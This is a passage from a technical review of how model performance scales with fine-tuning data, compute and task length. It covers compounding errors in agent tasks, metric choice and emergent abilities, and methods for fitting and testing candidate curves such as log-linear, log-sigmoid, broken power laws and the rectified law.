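The upward bend also depends on step accuracy staying log-linear, which cannot last because the line in the table reaches 100% after two more tenfold increases. Suppose the error per step halves with each tenfold increase, giving accuracies of 90%, 95%, 97.5% and 98.75%. Success over 20 steps is then 12%, 36%, 60% and 78%, which is roughly log-linear at first and then flattens. The longest task the model can complete at a given success rate still about doubles with each tenfold increase. Someone could therefore report either flattening or accelerating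 progress from the same four models, depending on whether they fixed the task length or the success rate.

### Do steps fail independently?

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) derives the same formula for feasible length and then tests its assumptions. Models received a dictionary that pairs words with numbers, saw one word per turn and had to keep a running total of the matching numbers. They had the plan and the knowledge they needed, so they could fail only in execution. Five of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% success within 15 turns. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, its success rate would still have been 86% after 15 turns.

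Accuracy per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models' earlier errors led to more errors. Inserting wrong totals into the history lowered accuracy at turn 100, and making the models larger did not prevent this. Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. These experiments varied model size, not fine-tuning data, but they show that a score on the first step can badly overstate success on a long task.

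Errors also cluster in real agent runs. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,518 runs. In software tasks, 3.0% of steps after a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps after a wrong one. At those rates, an agent would get about 4.8% of its steps wrong in the long run. If errors occurred independently at that overall rate, 25% of runs of 28 steps, the average length in the software tasks, would be error-free. The two measured rates imply about 43%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs. For a given average accuracy per step, clustering therefore raises the share of error-free runs.

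Agents also recover from mistakes, which the formula rules out. Rahman and colleagues found that 30.5% of runs with a first mistake still ended in success. Feedback seems to matter a lot. Agents fixing software, where a failing test exposes the error, solved the task 72% of the time, against 19% for agents working in a computer terminal. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026), a manual analysis of 36 tasks found that 39% to 44% of successful runs involved an error the agent noticed and repaired.

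In the most direct test of the multiplication, Wan, Nourian and colleagues (2026) at the software company Postman ran 19 models on single subtasks in simulated web services and on chains of up to 20 subtasks (*APIFlow-Bench*). Multiplying the single-subtask success rates predicted 41% success on the longest chains, but the models achieved 74%, excluding two chains that no model passed. Some of that gap comes from the grading, since the grader checks only the final result and the earlier steps that result depends on.

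Taken at face value, a chain of 20 subtasks behaved like about seven independent ones, which would remove most of the bend. With $k=7$, the step accuracies of 90%, 92%, 94% and 96% give task success of 48%, 56%, 65% and 75%, which is hard to tell from a log-linear curve. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) treats the product of step accuracies as only a baseline, because recovery and dependence between steps can push success well above or below it. That seems right, so a developer who cares about long tasks has to measure success on them.

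Wan and colleagues also show how much the measurement scale matters when comparing models. The gap between the best and worst models grew from 20 percentage points on single subtasks to 29 on the longest chains, but it shrank from 2.1 to 1.2 in log-odds.

A curve of success against task length doesn't show how failures arise within a task. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposes that an agent runs a constant risk of failure for each minute that a human would need. The task length at which the agent succeeds 80% of the time would then be about a third of the length at 50%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) instead finds that it is a quarter to a sixth. A risk that declines as the task goes on could explain this, but so could a mix of easy and hard tasks. If half of all tasks have a step accuracy of 99% and half have 81%, average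 success over 20 steps is 42%, compared with 12% if every task had the average step accuracy of 90%.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a curve based on one run per task cannot distinguish these explanations, however precise the measurements. Several runs of each task can distinguish them under some assumptions. Zhao's analysis of repeated runs is evidence against a constant or falling risk for five leading models, but those assumptions cannot be checked with the data, and the result is less clear in a newer release of the same data.

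### When loss and task scores part ways

In *Scaling Laws for Downstream Task Performance of Large Language Models*, Isik, Ponomareva and colleagues (2024) found cases where, unlike in the examples so far, different measures of performance move in different directions. They pre-trained a 3-billion-parameter model on web text in various languages and fine-tuned saved copies of it to translate from English into German, French or Romanian. They measured the loss and BLEU, a score based on the short runs of words that a translation shares with a human one. They plotted both against the amount of pre-training text, $D_p$, for three sizes of fine-tuning dataset.

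When the pre-training text included both languages of the pair, the two measures improved together but followed different formulas:

$$\text{loss}=E+\frac{A}{D_p^{\alpha}},\qquad \text{BLEU}=\left(\log(A'D_p^{\alpha'})\right)^{\beta}.$$

The formula for BLEU that Isik and colleagues call a log law is log-linear only if $\beta=1$. On a logarithmic data axis, the curve bends upward if $\beta>1$ and flattens if $\beta<1$.

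Loss and BLEU diverged when the pre-training text was a poor match for the task. For English-to-French translation after pre-training on English alone, loss kept falling as a power law as the pre-training text grew. With fine-tuning sets of 42 million and 210 million tokens, BLEU followed its own formula for a while, then fluctuated and sometimes dropped. With the full 21 billion tokens, BLEU barely depended on pre-training. The two measures did not diverge for German and Romanian under the same English-only pre-training, so a mismatch does not always cause the problem.

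The study doesn't fully explain this. Part of the reason is probably that loss measures how well the model predicts each token when the preceding text is correct, whereas BLEU scores text the model has written itself, including any mistakes. Because the horizontal axis is pre-training data, these results don't establish the shape of a fine-tuning data curve. But they show that a developer who tracked only the loss could keep adding data that made the translations worse. The repetition experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues showed the opposite risk, of stopping too early because the loss is rising.

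Accuracy on multiple-choice tests also depends on the probabilities of the wrong options. Suppose the probability of the correct option rises from 30% to 40% while that of the most tempting wrong one rises from 25% to 45%. The loss improves, but the answer changes from right to wrong. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five model families on twelve benchmarks and found that each step in converting the log-probability of the correct answer to accuracy weakened the relationship between performance and scale.

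### Are sudden jumps products of the metric?

Researchers call an ability "emergent" if small models lack it, larger ones have it, and the small models' scores could not have been used to predict it. The ten-token example shows how a strict measure could produce this pattern from steady improvement, and Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argue that most reported cases of emergence arise this way.

"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether sudden jumps in ability come from the choice of measure, using the GPT-3 family on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy on whole answers jumped with model size, but when the same outputs were scored by the number of wrong tokens, the improvement was smooth. A larger set of test questions also showed that the smaller models were slightly more accurate than chance, where a short test had recorded zero. On BIG-Bench,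 a large collection of test tasks, more than 92% of claimed emergent abilities appeared under two measures, exact match and multiple choice. The paper also produced apparent jumps in image models by choosing a measure that changes abruptly.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, responded with evidence of jumps that remain under continuous measures. They pre-trained more than 30 models and plotted performance against pre-training loss. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, accuracy stayed at the 25% expected from guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to climb. The probability of the correct option began to rise at the same point. The Brier score, the squared error of the predicted probabilities, started improving earlier, but until that point it was no better than the score for giving all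 four options equal probability.

In *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wu and Lo (2025) evaluated 56 models with a continuous score. The jump in performance remained on MMLU and arithmetic but disappeared on a set of Persian questions. They then sorted the questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the easy questions rose, dipped and rose again, while scores on the hard ones fell before rising. The two trends cancelled out in the average, which looked flat until both turned upward. Averaging over questions may therefore partly explain why a jump seems unpredictable, even when the measure is continuous.

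Averaging over training runs can hide a jump. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) describes results that split into two groups across random seeds. If some runs acquire an ability and others don't, the average score can rise gradually as the share of successful runs grows, even though no single run improves gradually. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) also found abrupt switches within pre-training runs when it measured probabilities instead of scoring answers as right or wrong.

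The choice of metric thus explains many of the reported jumps but not all, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) also concludes. Nearly all of this evidence concerns model size and pre-training, though some researchers use fine-tuning to predict where a larger model will jump. On a fine-tuning data curve, a jump in accuracy alone is weak evidence of a sudden change in the model. The jump can still matter a great deal in practice, since a partly correct answer is no use to someone who needs all of it to be right.

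### Which measures to report together

Anyone who calls a curve steeper than log-linear should say which performance measure shows this. A sound default is to report three measures from the same runs at every data size: the loss on correct answers, the score the decision depends on, and the log-odds of that score after correcting for guessing.

If the score curves upward while its log-odds rise in a straight line, the curve comes from the percentage scale and will flatten as the score approaches 100%. If the log-odds also curve upward, the improvement may be speeding up, and it is worth checking for leaked test answers and splitting the questions by difficulty. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends splitting questions this way, varying the prompts and using a continuous score before claiming emergence. If the loss improves while the score stalls or falls, the forecast should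 be based on the score.

When the score is near zero or chance, continuous measures may be the only ones that show progress, but converting them into a forecast of accuracy adds error. Krajewski and colleagues predicted accuracy better by fitting it directly than by predicting an intermediate measure first, but they left out runs less than five points above chance.

Developers should measure performance on the task they care about, because a score from another task can mislead, as chat win rates can about mathematics. For agents, they should test whole tasks, make several attempts at each, and report both the share of tasks solved at least once and the share solved every time. Wan and colleagues tested 19 models with five attempts per task. The share solved at least once ranged from 85% to 92% across models, and the share solved all five times ranged from 42% to 86%.

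## Fitting candidate curves and testing which one predicts

A developer who has finished the runs and settled on a measure still has to choose a formula. The most direct way is to hold out the scores from the largest datasets, fit each formula to the rest, and check which best predicts the held-out scores.

### Five formulas and their parameters

The developer should list the candidates before the largest runs finish, because anyone who tries enough formulas afterwards will find one that passes through every point. Five cover most published curves:

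| Curve | Formula | Free parameters | As data keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-linear | $P=a+b\log_2 D$ | 2 | passes 100% |
| Power law in accuracy | $P=cD^{k}$ | 2 | passes 100%, usually sooner |
| Power law with a floor | $L=E+A/D^{\beta}$ | 3 | loss approaches $E$ |
| Log-sigmoid | $P=P_0+\dfrac{A-P_0}{1+(M/D)^{B}}$ | 3 or 4 | score approaches $A$ |
| Smoothly broken power law, one break | $y=a+bD^{-c_0}\left(1+(D/d)^{1/f}\right)^{-c_1f}$ | 6 | follows the last segment |

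The log-sigmoid has three free parameters if the developer measures the starting level $P_0$, and four if they estimate it as part of the fit. When the metric is accuracy, the power law has a ceiling $A$ instead of a floor, $P=A-C/D^{\beta}$.

The last formula, from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), joins several power laws end to end with smooth bends. The limit is $a$, the overall height depends on $b$, and the first segment has slope $c_0$ when both axes are logarithmic. At the break, at dataset size $d$, the slope changes by $c_1$, more abruptly when $f$ is smaller. Each further break adds three parameters. With two breaks the formula has nine parameters, and the series by Kopiczko and colleagues has nine dataset sizes, so the formula could probably pass through every point in that series whatever the scores were.

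The power law with a floor and the log-sigmoid are both special cases of the broken power law. Removing the break gives the first, and setting $c_0=0$, $f=1/B$ and $c_1=B$ gives the second exactly, with $a$ as the ceiling. The broken power law will therefore always fit the measured points at least as well as either of them, so a closer fit to those points is not evidence for it.

A developer who mainly wants to know which way the curve bends can fit a single formula that covers all three cases:

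$$P=a+b\,\frac{D^{k}-1}{k}.$$

As $k$ approaches zero, the fraction approaches $\ln D$ and the curve becomes log-linear. If $b$ is positive, the curve is steeper than log-linear when $k$ is positive and flatter when $k$ is negative. If repeated runs give an interval for $k$ that includes zero, the measurements don't establish whether the curve is log-linear.

### Where to put the base model

The base model has had zero fine-tuning examples, and the logarithm of zero is undefined. Its score therefore cannot be plotted on a logarithmic data axis, even though it is often the most precisely measured score.

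Some analysts add a constant to every dataset size before taking logarithms, which can bend the curve. Suppose a base model scores 10%, and fine-tuning on 1,000 and 10,000 examples raises that to 20% and 30%. If the analyst adds 1 to each size, the first ten-point gain takes ten doublings and the second takes 3.3, so the curve bends sharply upward. If the analyst adds 1,000 instead, the first gain takes one doubling and the second takes 2.5, so the curve bends downward.

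Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem in their reinforcement learning study. They fixed the starting level in both formulas at the base model's measured score and left that score out of the fit. Their log-linear formula is

$$R(C)=R_0+B_{\text{lin}}\ln(C/C_{\text{ref}}),$$

where $C$ is compute, $R_0$ is the base score and $C_{\text{ref}}$ is the amount of compute at which the line reaches that score. In their fits against training steps, the lines reached it between steps 8 and 31. Before then, each line gives a score below the base model's. Every rising log-linear curve has such a point, so none can describe the whole path from the base model.

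Other formulas can fit a flat start. A broken power law can begin with a segment of zero slope at the base model's level, and the rectified law of Lin and colleagues adds a constant, fitted to the measurements, to the data term. For a log-linear fit, the simplest choice that isn't misleading is to draw the base score as a horizontal line and fit only the fine-tuned models.

### Running the held-out test

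The procedure has six steps:

1. Write down the candidate formulas, the held-out sizes and the error measure.
2. Fit each formula to all the runs at the smaller sizes, starting the search from many different parameter values.
3. Predict the average score at each held-out size and record the miss in percentage points, or in units of loss.
4. Resample the runs at each size with replacement, refit every formula, and repeat this about a thousand times to get intervals for the parameters and predictions.
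5. Compare the misses with one another and with the variation between runs.
6. Refit the formulas that survive to all the sizes, and publish a forecast from each.

Step 2 needs many starting values because a search for the best S-curve or broken power law can stop at a fit that beats only similar ones. Cheng and colleagues note that even with several starts, their search doesn't guarantee the best fit overall. Ordinary least squares gives large errors so much weight that one failed run can tilt the curve. The Huber loss limits this effect because it grows in proportion to a large error, not to its square.

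Step 3 has to use the same error measure for every candidate curve. Fitting a power law to the logarithm of the score minimises proportional errors, while fitting a log-linear curve to the score itself minimises errors in points, so the two fits can't be meaningfully compared by their own measures.

Choosing the number of breaks in a broken power law requires a second held-out set, because a developer who used the test sizes to choose it would be fitting the curve to them. Caballero and colleagues suggest withholding the largest of the fitting sizes and choosing the number of breaks that best predicts the results at those sizes, without using the final test sizes.

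Forecasters report the intervals in step 4 less often than they should. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) observes that most existing methods return a single best curve, and proposes a Bayesian method instead. In an early example, Ivgi, Carmon and Berant (2022) computed intervals from repeated runs in *Scaling Laws Under the Microscope*, though they varied model size instead of data. They fine-tuned each model five times per task, drew 1,000 resampled sets of results, and fitted a line to each set. The middle 95% of the lines gave an interval for the slope and for every point on the line. Such an interval covers variation between runs but not the possibility that the formula is wrong, which the forecaster has to assess by comparing formulas.

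Predicting one doubling well doesn't show that a formula can forecast a hundredfold increase. A developer who wants to forecast that far should withhold as wide a range of dataset sizes as the budget allows. With eight or nine sizes, the developer can repeat the test, fitting the five smallest to predict the sixth, then the six smallest to predict the seventh. If the prediction errors grow or keep the same sign, the formula has the wrong curvature.

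### Why a high correlation proves little

Authors often support a log-linear claim with the correlation between score and $\log D$, or with $R^2$, the share of the variation in scores that the fitted curve accounts for. For a straight line fitted by least squares, $R^2$ is the square of the correlation. Both are high for almost any rising data curve.

This follows from arithmetic when the sizes are evenly spaced on the logarithmic axis. With three sizes, any rising series of scores has a correlation of at least 0.87 with log size. With five, the minimum is 0.71, and only a curve that stays flat and jumps at one end comes near it. Scores that double with every doubling of the data, which is about as far from log-linear as a real curve is likely to get, have a correlation of 0.93 over five sizes. Scores that level off, such as 20%, 30%, 34%, 35% and 35%, have a correlation of 0.87.

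The middle of an S-curve is harder still to tell from a line. Suppose the true curve goes from 0% to 100%, and a developer fits a line to the scores at five sizes, from 1,000 to 16,000 examples:

| Examples | True score | Fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| 2,000 | 33.3% | 34.7% |
| 4,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 8,000 | 66.7% | 65.3% |
| 16,000 | 80.0% | 80.7% |
| 32,000 (held out) | 88.9% | 96.0% |
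| 64,000 (held out) | 94.1% | 111.3% |

The line fits the first five sizes with a correlation of 0.999 and is never off by more than 1.4 points. At the next doubling its prediction is 7 points too high, and at the one after that it predicts an impossible score. Testing the line on a single held-out run at 32,000 examples would have revealed the problem despite the high correlation.

These problems are worse when there are few dataset sizes. With four sizes, fitting a line leaves only two measurements to spare, and fitting a power law with a floor leaves one, so a near-perfect fit is unsurprising. The correlation of 0.99 for the counting models in *ACE-Brain-0.6* shows that their scores rose fairly steadily with data, but it doesn't rule out a moderate bend in either direction.

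Ivgi and colleagues fitted power laws to the scores of small language models on nine tasks, then predicted the score of a model about ten times larger. The predictions were within 3% of the true score on the four tasks where $R^2$ was above 0.95, and off by 1% to 18% on the other five. A high $R^2$ was therefore some evidence of an accurate prediction in their experiments, where each size had several runs and a power law seems to have been roughly the right formula.

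A low $R^2$ was much less informative. The 1% error came from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, which had the lowest $R^2$ at 0.75. Scores on BoolQ barely changed with model size, so there was little trend to fit and little room for a prediction to go wrong. $R^2$ compares the trend with the scatter around it, so it doesn't measure how many points a prediction will be off by.

### Zhang and colleagues on fine-tuning loss

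The main earlier reference for how fine-tuning loss falls with data is *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, by Zhang, Liu and colleagues at Google (2024). They pre-trained models of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 billion parameters and fine-tuned them to translate from English into German or Chinese and to summarise news in four languages. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with prompt tuning, which trains only a short run of vectors placed before the input. The largest dataset had 25 million examples. Each point was the average of three runs on different random subsets.

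At each model size, a power law with a floor described the loss well. They then looked for one formula covering both the number of examples $D$ and a second factor $X$, such as model size, and compared a multiplicative form with an additive one:

$$L=\frac{A}{X^{\alpha}D^{\beta}}+E,\qquad L=\frac{A}{X^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}+E.$$

Doubling the data lowers the loss by the same amount for every model under the additive form, but by less for larger models under the multiplicative form. With the multiplicative exponent fitted for full fine-tuning on German, $\alpha=0.52$, the reduction for a model 16 times larger is about a quarter as big.

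For model size, the average held-out errors across the three fine-tuning methods were:

| Task | Multiplicative | Additive |
|---|---|---|
| English to German | 0.0048 | 0.0079 |
| English to Chinese | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Summarisation | 0.014 | 0.013 |

Zhang and colleagues also ran the comparison with either the amount of pre-training data or the number of adapter parameters as the second factor. Across all nine comparisons, the multiplicative form had the lower error in five and the additive form in four, including all three on summarisation. They adopted the multiplicative form, which is a reasonable default because it has one fewer parameter, but the evidence for it is weak outside German translation.

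The small errors are weaker evidence about the effect of extra data than they appear. The largest fitted and held-out datasets had 4 and 4.5 million examples for German, 20 and 25 million for Chinese, and 800,000 and 900,000 for summarisation. For LoRA and prompt tuning, they had 90,000 and 100,000. Each step is at most about a third of a doubling, so almost any smooth curve would pass such a test.

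The results also don't distinguish a power law from a log-linear fall in loss when the exponent is small. For LoRA on Chinese, $\beta$ was 0.025. Over the fitted range of 8,000 to 90,000 examples, a power law with that exponent differs from a straight line on a logarithmic data axis by less than 0.1% of the loss above the floor. The floor is equally uncertain. On the same summarisation test, its fitted value was 0.98 for full fine-tuning, 0.2 for LoRA and 0.0005 for prompt tuning. Fine-tuning methods may differ in the lowest loss they can reach, but a spread that wide suggests that the measurements hardly constrain the floor.

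The test across model sizes was more demanding because it extrapolated from 8 to 16 billion parameters, and the formula sometimes failed. At 16 billion, the predictions for Chinese translation missed badly for LoRA and prompt tuning, with held-out errors of 0.026 and 0.019, about five times those for German. Zhang and colleagues suggest that one cause was having only four smaller models to fit. Another was that the 16-billion-parameter English–Chinese model had been unstable in pre-training and, even before fine-tuning, was worse than its own pre-training curve predicted. Their tuning may also have contributed, since they chose learning rates and batch sizes on the 1-billion-parameter model and kept them for the rest. A joint formula assumes that the larger model differs from the smaller ones only in size, which may not hold if one pre-training run goes badly.

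### What broken power laws can and cannot predict

Caballero and colleagues tested their broken power law against four simpler formulas, including a power law with and without a floor, on a public collection of curves. For most of the curves, the horizontal axis was the amount of pre-training data. The broken power law predicted held-out points most accurately on 69% of the image-classification curves and 75% of the language curves. The next best formulas were most accurate on 14% and 10%, respectively.

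These are strong results for a formula with so many parameters, and they show that real curves often have bends that a single power law misses. But on some curves the broken power law predicted much worse than a simpler formula. When one image model had to recognise objects from ten examples per class, its error was 0.21 on a logarithmic scale, against 0.13 for a plain power law. The curves in the collection also had more points than most fine-tuning studies collect, and Caballero and colleagues warn that a few measurements may not be enough to fit the formula.

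Their experiment on four-digit addition shows a limit on extrapolation that more careful fitting can't remove. They trained a tiny model on between 144 and 1,008 sums and averaged more than a thousand runs at each size. The curve steepened sharply at around 415 examples. The formula predicted the rest of the curve only if the fit included runs with at least 720 examples, well past that point. They then simulated the same curve without noise, as if they had infinitely many runs, and the fit still needed points up to about 415 examples.

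So averaging more runs on small datasets improves the estimate of the current segment but barely helps predict a sharp break at larger dataset sizes. A forecast from any of the five formulas depends on the unstated assumption that no such break lies between the last measurement and the target.

### S-curves and lines in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning studies include some of the best-documented comparisons of log-linear and log-sigmoid curves. Their horizontal axis is compute or training steps, and their points are successive measurements from one run, so neighbouring points share most of their random variation. The fitting problem is otherwise the same as for fine-tuning data.

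Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 48,000 mathematics problems and added 5,000 coding problems in a second run. They fitted both formulas, the log-sigmoid and the line, to the scores up to step 200 and continued the runs to step 350. In one figure caption, they report $R^2$ above 0.99 on average. This may refer to fits to the averaged scores, because the values for single benchmarks are lower. For fits against GPU-hours, the single-benchmark values range from 0.86 to 0.99 for the log-sigmoid and from 0.85 to 0.98 for the line.

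The table below shows what the two formulas give with the published coefficients for training steps. Each cell lists the log-sigmoid value first and the log-linear value second. MATH500 is a set of mathematics problems and LiveCodeBench a set of programming problems.

| Training data and test | Step 200 | Step 350 | Step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, AIME 2024 | 33.7% / 33.8% | 36.0% / 38.2% | 37.8% / 51.9% |
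| Mathematics, MATH500 | 87.6% / 87.3% | 90.2% / 89.4% | 96.3% / 96.0% |
| Mathematics, LiveCodeBench | 35.1% / 34.7% | 36.8% / 35.6% | 45.5% / 38.4% |
| Mathematics and code, AIME 2024 | 44.7% / 47.3% | 45.5% / 54.9% | 45.8% / 78.5% |
| Mathematics and code, MATH500 | 88.9% / 89.4% | 89.9% / 91.8% | 90.8% / 99.3% |

For the mathematics run on AIME 2024, the two curves agree almost exactly at the end of the fitted range but differ by 14 points after ten times as many steps. For the same run on MATH500, they give nearly identical forecasts even at step 2,000. The steepest line, for AIME 2024 with coding problems included, would pass 100% before step 10,000.

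An S-curve can be a less cautious choice than a line. On LiveCodeBench, the log-sigmoid for the mathematics run has its midpoint near step 20,000, a hundred times beyond the fitted range, and its ceiling is 100%, the highest value the fit allowed. The fitted range therefore falls in the lower half of the S, where the curve bends upward, so it predicts faster growth than the line does. Cheng and colleagues describe the midpoint as weakly identified.

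The fitted ceilings can also depend on the choice of x-axis. For the run with coding problems, the log-sigmoid puts the LiveCodeBench ceiling at 48.5% when plotted against GPU-hours and at 38.0% when plotted against steps. The model scored 36.7% at step 200, so the first fit implies about 12 points left to gain and the second about one.

How well a curve fitted the measured range was a poor guide to how well it predicted later scores. In the mathematics run, the log-sigmoid had the higher $R^2$ on four of the five benchmarks, but the later scores stayed closer to the line. In the run with coding problems, the line fitted slightly better on ACPBench, a test of planning, but the log-sigmoid predicted the later scores better. Predictions were more reliable on mathematics, which both runs trained on, than on coding and planning.

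A proof by Cheng and colleagues gives a theoretical reason to expect this ambiguity. They analysed a simplified model of reinforcement learning with one training prompt, in which improvement comes from choosing valid strategies more often. Both formulas approximate its progress over a limited range, with an error that shrinks as the square of the range's width, so either will fit if the range is short enough.

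Khatri and colleagues used a longer run and a less noisy measure. They scored the model on 1,000 problems held out from the training data, with 16 answers to each, and fitted a curve to the scores from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours of a 100,000 GPU-hour run. For a larger model, a curve fitted to the first 16,000 GPU-hours matched its results up to 45,000.

Their comparison of the S-curve with a power law that has a ceiling shows how to test a formula's stability by changing where the fit starts. Starting at 5,000 GPU-hours instead of 1,500 lowered the power law's ceiling from 100% to 74% but left the S-curve's at 64.5%, close to where the run levelled off. The power law gave the right ceiling only when fitted to a late stretch, such as 30,000 to 60,000 GPU-hours. The search for the S-curve considered only ceilings between 45% and 80%, so it could not have produced the power law's 100%. But 64.5%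 is well inside those limits, so they probably did not determine the result.

Khatri and colleagues also repeated a smaller version of the run three times, and the fitted ceiling varied by about 2 percentage points either way. A one-point difference between the fitted ceilings of two training methods may therefore not be a real difference.

The two studies don't conflict, because Khatri and colleagues' run had begun to level off within the fitted range and Cheng and colleagues' mathematics run hadn't clearly done so.

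### Which extra measurement separates the candidates

The most useful extra run is the one where the surviving formulas disagree most compared with the noise. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ points and two forecasts differ by $g$ points, separating them by three standard errors takes about

$$n=\left(\frac{3\sigma}{g}\right)^2$$

runs. With $\sigma=1$, the 2.2-point gap on AIME 2024 at step 350 would need two runs, while the 0.7-point gap on MATH500 would need about 17. Both numbers are minimums, because they treat the fitted curves as exact.

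To distinguish a line from an S-curve whose scores are already past the midpoint, the developer needs a larger dataset, ideally four times the size of the last one. A power law in accuracy also differs from the line at small dataset sizes, where runs take far less compute. In the earlier example, with 20% at 1,000 examples and 30% at 10,000, the two curves differ by five points at 100,000 examples and by about three at 100. The small run is worth doing first, though a formula can fail at very small sizes for reasons that don't apply at large ones.

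An S-curve and a power law with a ceiling need measurements near or below the midpoint. Far above it, the S-curve becomes

$$P\approx A-\frac{(A-P_0)M^{B}}{D^{B}},$$

which is a power law with a ceiling, so the two formulas agree about large datasets once they agree about $A$. More runs at the top of the range would help to locate the ceiling, but they would not show which formula is right.

If the developer can't afford a run that would distinguish between the candidate curves, they should publish the forecast from each. For the mathematics run on AIME 2024, they would report a range of 38% to 52% at step 2,000 and give the formula behind each end.

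## Extrapolating from small datasets

Small fine-tuning runs cost little, so many forecasts start from a few hundred or a few thousand examples. But the early part of a data curve is often a poor guide to the rest. Some curves start flat and steepen later, so a line through the early points predicts too little improvement. Others start steep because the model is mostly learning the format of the answers, so the line predicts too much.

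Lin and colleagues measured curves of both kinds. They fine-tuned 30 models, with 100 million to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks: translating English into Chinese, writing headlines for news stories, and following a mixture of written instructions. The dataset sizes doubled from 200 to 1,638,400 examples, and each loss is the average of three runs. Here are three of the curves:

| Model and task | Before fine-tuning | 200 | 3,200 | 51,200 | 819,200 |
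|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, instructions | 4.86 | 4.39 | 3.89 | 2.99 | 1.98 |
| OPT-6.7B, instructions | 4.44 | 2.02 | 1.92 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Phi-2, translation | 1.86 | 2.27 | 1.80 | 1.26 | 0.86 |

For GPT-2, a log-linear line through the losses at 200 and 3,200 examples predicts a loss of 2.90 at 819,200, nearly one unit above the measured value. By contrast, almost nine-tenths of OPT-6.7B's total improvement came from the first 200 examples, and its loss then fell by only about 0.025 per doubling of the data. Phi-2's translation loss rose at first and did not fall below its initial value until 3,200 examples, so a developer who stopped at 800 would have concluded that fine-tuning did harm. Three other models also had a higher translation loss after 200 examples than before fine-tuning.

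### The rectified law

The ordinary formula for fine-tuning loss is a power law with a floor, $L=B/D^{\beta}+E$. On log-log axes, this curve can only become less steep as the dataset size $D$ grows. Each doubling of $D$ cuts the removable part of the loss, $B/D^{\beta}$, by the same fraction, but the floor $E$ makes up more of the remaining loss, so each cut is a smaller share of the total. The formula therefore cannot fit a curve that starts flat and then steepens, where early doublings cut the loss by a smaller fraction than later ones. Lin and colleagues prove that the same limit applies to a more general version of the formula, with an extra exponent on the whole expression.

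Their rectified law adds one term to the denominator:

$$L(D)=\frac{B}{D_l+D^{\beta}}+E.$$

- $E$ is the loss that the model would approach with unlimited data.
- $D_l$, the "pre-learned data size", stands for what the model learned about the task in pre-training.
- $\beta$ sets how quickly new examples add to that.
- $B$ sets the scale of the removable loss, which is $B/D_l$ before any fine-tuning.

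While $D^{\beta}$ is much smaller than $D_l$, new examples barely change the denominator, so the loss barely changes. Once $D^{\beta}$ is much larger, $D_l$ becomes negligible and the loss follows the ordinary law. $D_l$ corresponds to $D_l^{1/\beta}$ examples, the size at which half of the removable loss has gone. Despite its name, $D_l$ isn't itself a number of examples, because the formula adds it to $D^{\beta}$, not $D$.

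The rectified law is the log-sigmoid written in different notation. Setting $M=D_l^{1/\beta}$ gives the same S-curve, with its midpoint at $M$ and its limit at $E$. The pre-power phase is the flat part at the start of the curve.

Take an invented case with $B=1500$, $D_l=1000$, $\beta=0.6$ and $E=1$. The loss before fine-tuning is 2.5, and the midpoint is at 100,000 examples. The table compares this curve with a log-linear line through its first two points, and with another rectified curve that has a floor of 2 instead of 1 ($B=118$, $D_l=231$ and the same $\beta$):

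| Curve | 200 | 3,200 | 51,200 | 819,200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectified law, floor of 1 | 2.46 | 2.33 | 1.90 | 1.33 |
| Log-linear line | 2.46 | 2.33 | 2.20 | 2.06 |
| Rectified law, floor of 2 | 2.46 | 2.33 | 2.13 | 2.03 |

The log-linear line misses most of the later improvement, and choosing the right formula would not have been enough to avoid this. The two rectified curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere between 200 and 3,200 examples, so measurements in that range could easily fail to distinguish them, yet their final values differ by 0.7.

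The same thing happened with real models. On translation, increasing the fine-tuning data from 200 to 3,200 examples reduced the loss of mT5-base, a multilingual model, by 6.5%, and that of LaMini-GPT-774M, a GPT-2 model with extra instruction training, by 7.8%. By 1,638,400 examples, mT5-base's loss had fallen by 28% in total and LaMini-GPT-774M's by 69%. A flat start can therefore precede a large or a modest gain, and the rectified law can't predict which until the measurements reach the bend.

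### How well the rectified law holds up

Across all models and tasks, the rectified law had an average fitting error of 0.007, against 0.036 for the ordinary law. These are errors on the fitted points, not on predictions, and they are on a logarithmic scale, so they are roughly 0.7% and 3.6% of the loss. Both laws had four free parameters, so extra flexibility does not explain the better fit. The benefit was largest on translation, where many curves started flat and the average errors were 0.012 and 0.063. On headlines the errors were 0.005 and 0.011, and for OPT-6.7B on instructions the two laws fitted equally well.

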